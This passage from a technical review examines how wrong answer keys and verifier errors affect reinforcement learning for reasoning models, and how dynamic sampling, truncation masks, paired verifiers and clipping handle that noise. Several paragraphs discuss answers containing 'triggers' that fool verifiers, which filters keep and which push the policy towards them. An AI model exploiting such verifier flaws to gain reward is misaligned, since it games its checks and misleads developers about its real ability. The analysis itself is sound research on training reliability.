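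Zhu and Kang also studied real errors in BIRD, a data set that pairs questions with database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is stronger evidence than the mathematics result, because people made these errors in ordinary work and the models came from several families.

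#### What survives

Shao and colleagues' broader finding still holds, that Qwen2.5-Math can score much higher after training on rewards that carry no information about correctness. The claim that wrong answer keys work almost as well as correct ones has not held up. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues removed the figure for incorrect labels from their abstract and added that such gains may not reflect a real improvement in ability. Zhu and Kang's result supports the suggestion that wrong keys act partly as a reward for format.

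The correct keys hidden in the data probably explain only part of the disagreement between the two studies. If losses grow steadily between 10% and 100% wrong keys, a model trained with 16.4% correct keys should lose about 1.5 points less than one trained with none. The studies' losses on MATH-500 differ by 4 points, so differences in training or testing must account for the rest.

Zhu and Kang go too far when they call earlier findings of robustness invalid in general. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, so the errors did not consistently favour particular wrong answers. Random answer keys also differ from random rewards. When Zhu and Kang replaced each reference answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell to 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. A coin flip rewards half of all answers, but a random key rewards almost none, and a lone match in a group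 of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9.

These results also show that J predicts the effect of wrong keys poorly. J is close to zero for random numbers, which should lead to aimless drift, and clearly negative for the model's own mistakes, which should lead to collapse. However, the random numbers did more harm than the model's own mistakes.

It is still unclear why random rewards help Qwen2.5-Math. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also report that only correct rewards gave steady gains on new problems. This casts doubt on any absolute gain measured with Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500. It matters less for the gap between correct and wrong keys, which Zhu and Kang also found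 on competition problems published after the model's release.

### Dropping groups with identical rewards

Several common training techniques discard some of the data, and developers sometimes expect this to remove noise too. *DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which drops every group whose answers all have the same reward and generates new groups until the batch is full.

The dropped groups had no gradient, so refilling the batch with mixed-reward groups does not change the direction of the expected gradient. It only increases its size, dividing it by the share of groups with mixed rewards. A KL penalty would complicate this, but *DAPO* does not use one. The update is less noisy because every group in the batch contributes a gradient.

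The filter does not remove verifier errors, and some groups pass it only because of an error. Suppose the policy cannot solve a question and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers at random. In 56% of groups of 16, the verifier will accept at least one wrong answer, and the group will stay in the batch. If half the questions are of this kind and the policy solves the others about half the time, 36% of the refilled batch consists of groups with no correct answer.

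Triggers are a worse case because, when most answers contain one, the filter drops the groups in which every answer has it and keeps groups in which some answers lack it and are wrong. Training on the groups it keeps pushes the policy further towards the trigger.

Adding dynamic sampling to *DAPO*'s other changes raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change. This gain reflects the value of fuller batches rather than of filtering out verifier errors, since the training set had been built from whole-number answers to avoid those errors. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) reports that dynamic sampling typically requires sampling about three times as many answers as the training batch needs.

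### Masking truncated answers

Developers limit the length of answers to save computation. An answer that reaches the limit has no final result, so the verifier marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound. *PAEC* (2026) found that the limit cut off about a tenth of answers early in training, and that the policy then learned to write shorter ones. A truncation mask leaves the cut-off answers out of the loss.

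Masking truncated answers removes one kind of false negative but skews the remaining data towards answers that finished in time. Suppose a long method is right 80% of the time when it finishes but hits the length limit in 40% of attempts, while a short method always finishes and is right 60% of the time. If truncated answers are marked wrong, the long method's average reward is 0.48 and training favours the short one. If they are masked, its average is 0.8 and training favours the long one. Masking is the right choice if users will allow longer answers than training did, but not if the limit stays the same.

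The mask's measured benefit depends on the token limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared training with and without the mask at four limits. The mask clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of answers initially exceeded the limit. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000 it lowered scores by 1.2 points on each of two mathematics benchmarks and by 1.5 and 2.9 points on two programming benchmarks. The mathematics differences could be due to chance, though all four scores fell.

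*Part I* (2025), a comparison of popular training techniques, found the same pattern with limits of 8,000 and 20,000 tokens and examined the answers that the mask removed. At the lower limit, many contained reasonable work that needed more tokens to finish. At the higher limit, most were repeating themselves or failing to stop, so it was correct to mark them wrong.

*DAPO* is an exception. With a limit of about 20,000 tokens, the mask raised its AIME score from 30 to 36. It then added a penalty that grows gradually over the last 4,096 tokens, which discourages overlong answers without treating them all as equally wrong and raised the score from 38 to 41.

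### Verifiers that disagree

Developers with two verifiers can drop the answers on which the verifiers disagree. If both have the error rates of the language-model verifier in the previous section (ρ+ = 0.336 and ρ− = 0.162) and their errors are independent, this filter lowers the false-positive rate to 0.20 and the false-negative rate to 0.04 among the answers it keeps, raising J from 0.50 to 0.76. It discards 27% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones.

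Dropping every prompt on which the two judges disagree about any answer discards far more data. The judges agree on all eight answers for only about 1% of prompts when the policy is right 10% of the time, and for 6.5% when it is right 90% of the time. The filter would therefore remove nearly all the data and leave a batch dominated by easy prompts. Using the average of the two verdicts as the reward keeps all the data, leaves J at 0.50, and halves the variance due to verifier errors.

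The calculation is optimistic because real judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent judges. A trigger that fools both verifiers makes them agree, so the filter keeps the most harmful answers.

In the closest test in reinforcement learning, weighting answers worked better than dropping them. There was no answer key, so the policy's most common answer served as the label, and a software tool checked the answers being counted. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool approved were correct. Giving approved answers extra weight still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while discarding the unapproved answers made results worse. Gupta and Joshi found no tests within reinforcement learning of methods that combine several judges' verdicts.

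One method uses a small language model as a second verifier. The model rechecks every answer that a rule-based checker rejects and can overturn the rejection. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by 6%. The method suits checkers that reject too many correct answers, but any wrong answer the small model accepts becomes a new error.

### Clipping

Clipping discards part of an update instead of part of the data. After generating a batch, the algorithm may take several training steps on it, during which a token's probability can drift from its original value. With the usual settings, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by more than 20% in an answer with a positive advantage, or fallen by more than 20% in an answer with a negative advantage.

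This rule treats common and rare tokens differently. Suppose the rewards are coin flips, so that positive and negative advantages are equally likely. If a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, only the negative advantages still count, and they push it back down. If it has fallen by more than 20%, only the positive ones count, and they push it back up. A token whose probability started above 0.83 can never rise by 20%, so this effect can only push it up. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore strengthens existing behaviours such as writing code, even when the rewards are random. When they switched clipping off, the steady improvement with random rewards disappeared and the results varied widely between runs. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi, it found the effect too small to provide a learning signal and observed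 similar gains in models outside the Qwen family.

*DAPO* raised the upper limit from 20% to 28% so that the probability of rare tokens could increase more, and its AIME score rose from 36 to 38. *Part I* found that a higher limit helped instruction-tuned models but did little for base models and sometimes harmed them.

Clipping can make noisy training more stable, as in the short test by El Mansouri and colleagues, but it also makes the effect of noise harder to predict. Plesner and colleagues point out that, with clipping, reversing all the rewards in a group no longer exactly reverses its update, so the factor 1 − 2ε is only approximate. Clipping mainly delays the effect of a systematic error, because the next batch pushes the model in the same direction.

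### The filters with half the keys wrong

Zhu and Kang tested most of these techniques together by training on data in which 50% of the keys were wrong. Their version of DAPO combined dynamic sampling, a truncation mask, a length penalty and the higher clipping limit. They also tried Dr. GRPO, two other methods that change the clipping or reweight the updates, and the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, to which they gave the true error rate.

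None of the five methods beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. A method could still have gained more than two points on a single benchmark, but the accuracy curves were almost indistinguishable during training. On the database queries, the forward correction was the only one of these methods tested, and it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below training on corrected examples.

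The failure was to be expected. Dynamic sampling keeps a question whose wrong key matches a common mistake, because some answers to it are accepted and others rejected. The truncation mask also keeps these answers, since they can be short and complete. The forward correction uses one error rate for all questions, but these data require reversing the signal on half the questions and leaving it unchanged on the rest. That requires knowing which keys are wrong, and checking the keys was the only remedy that worked.
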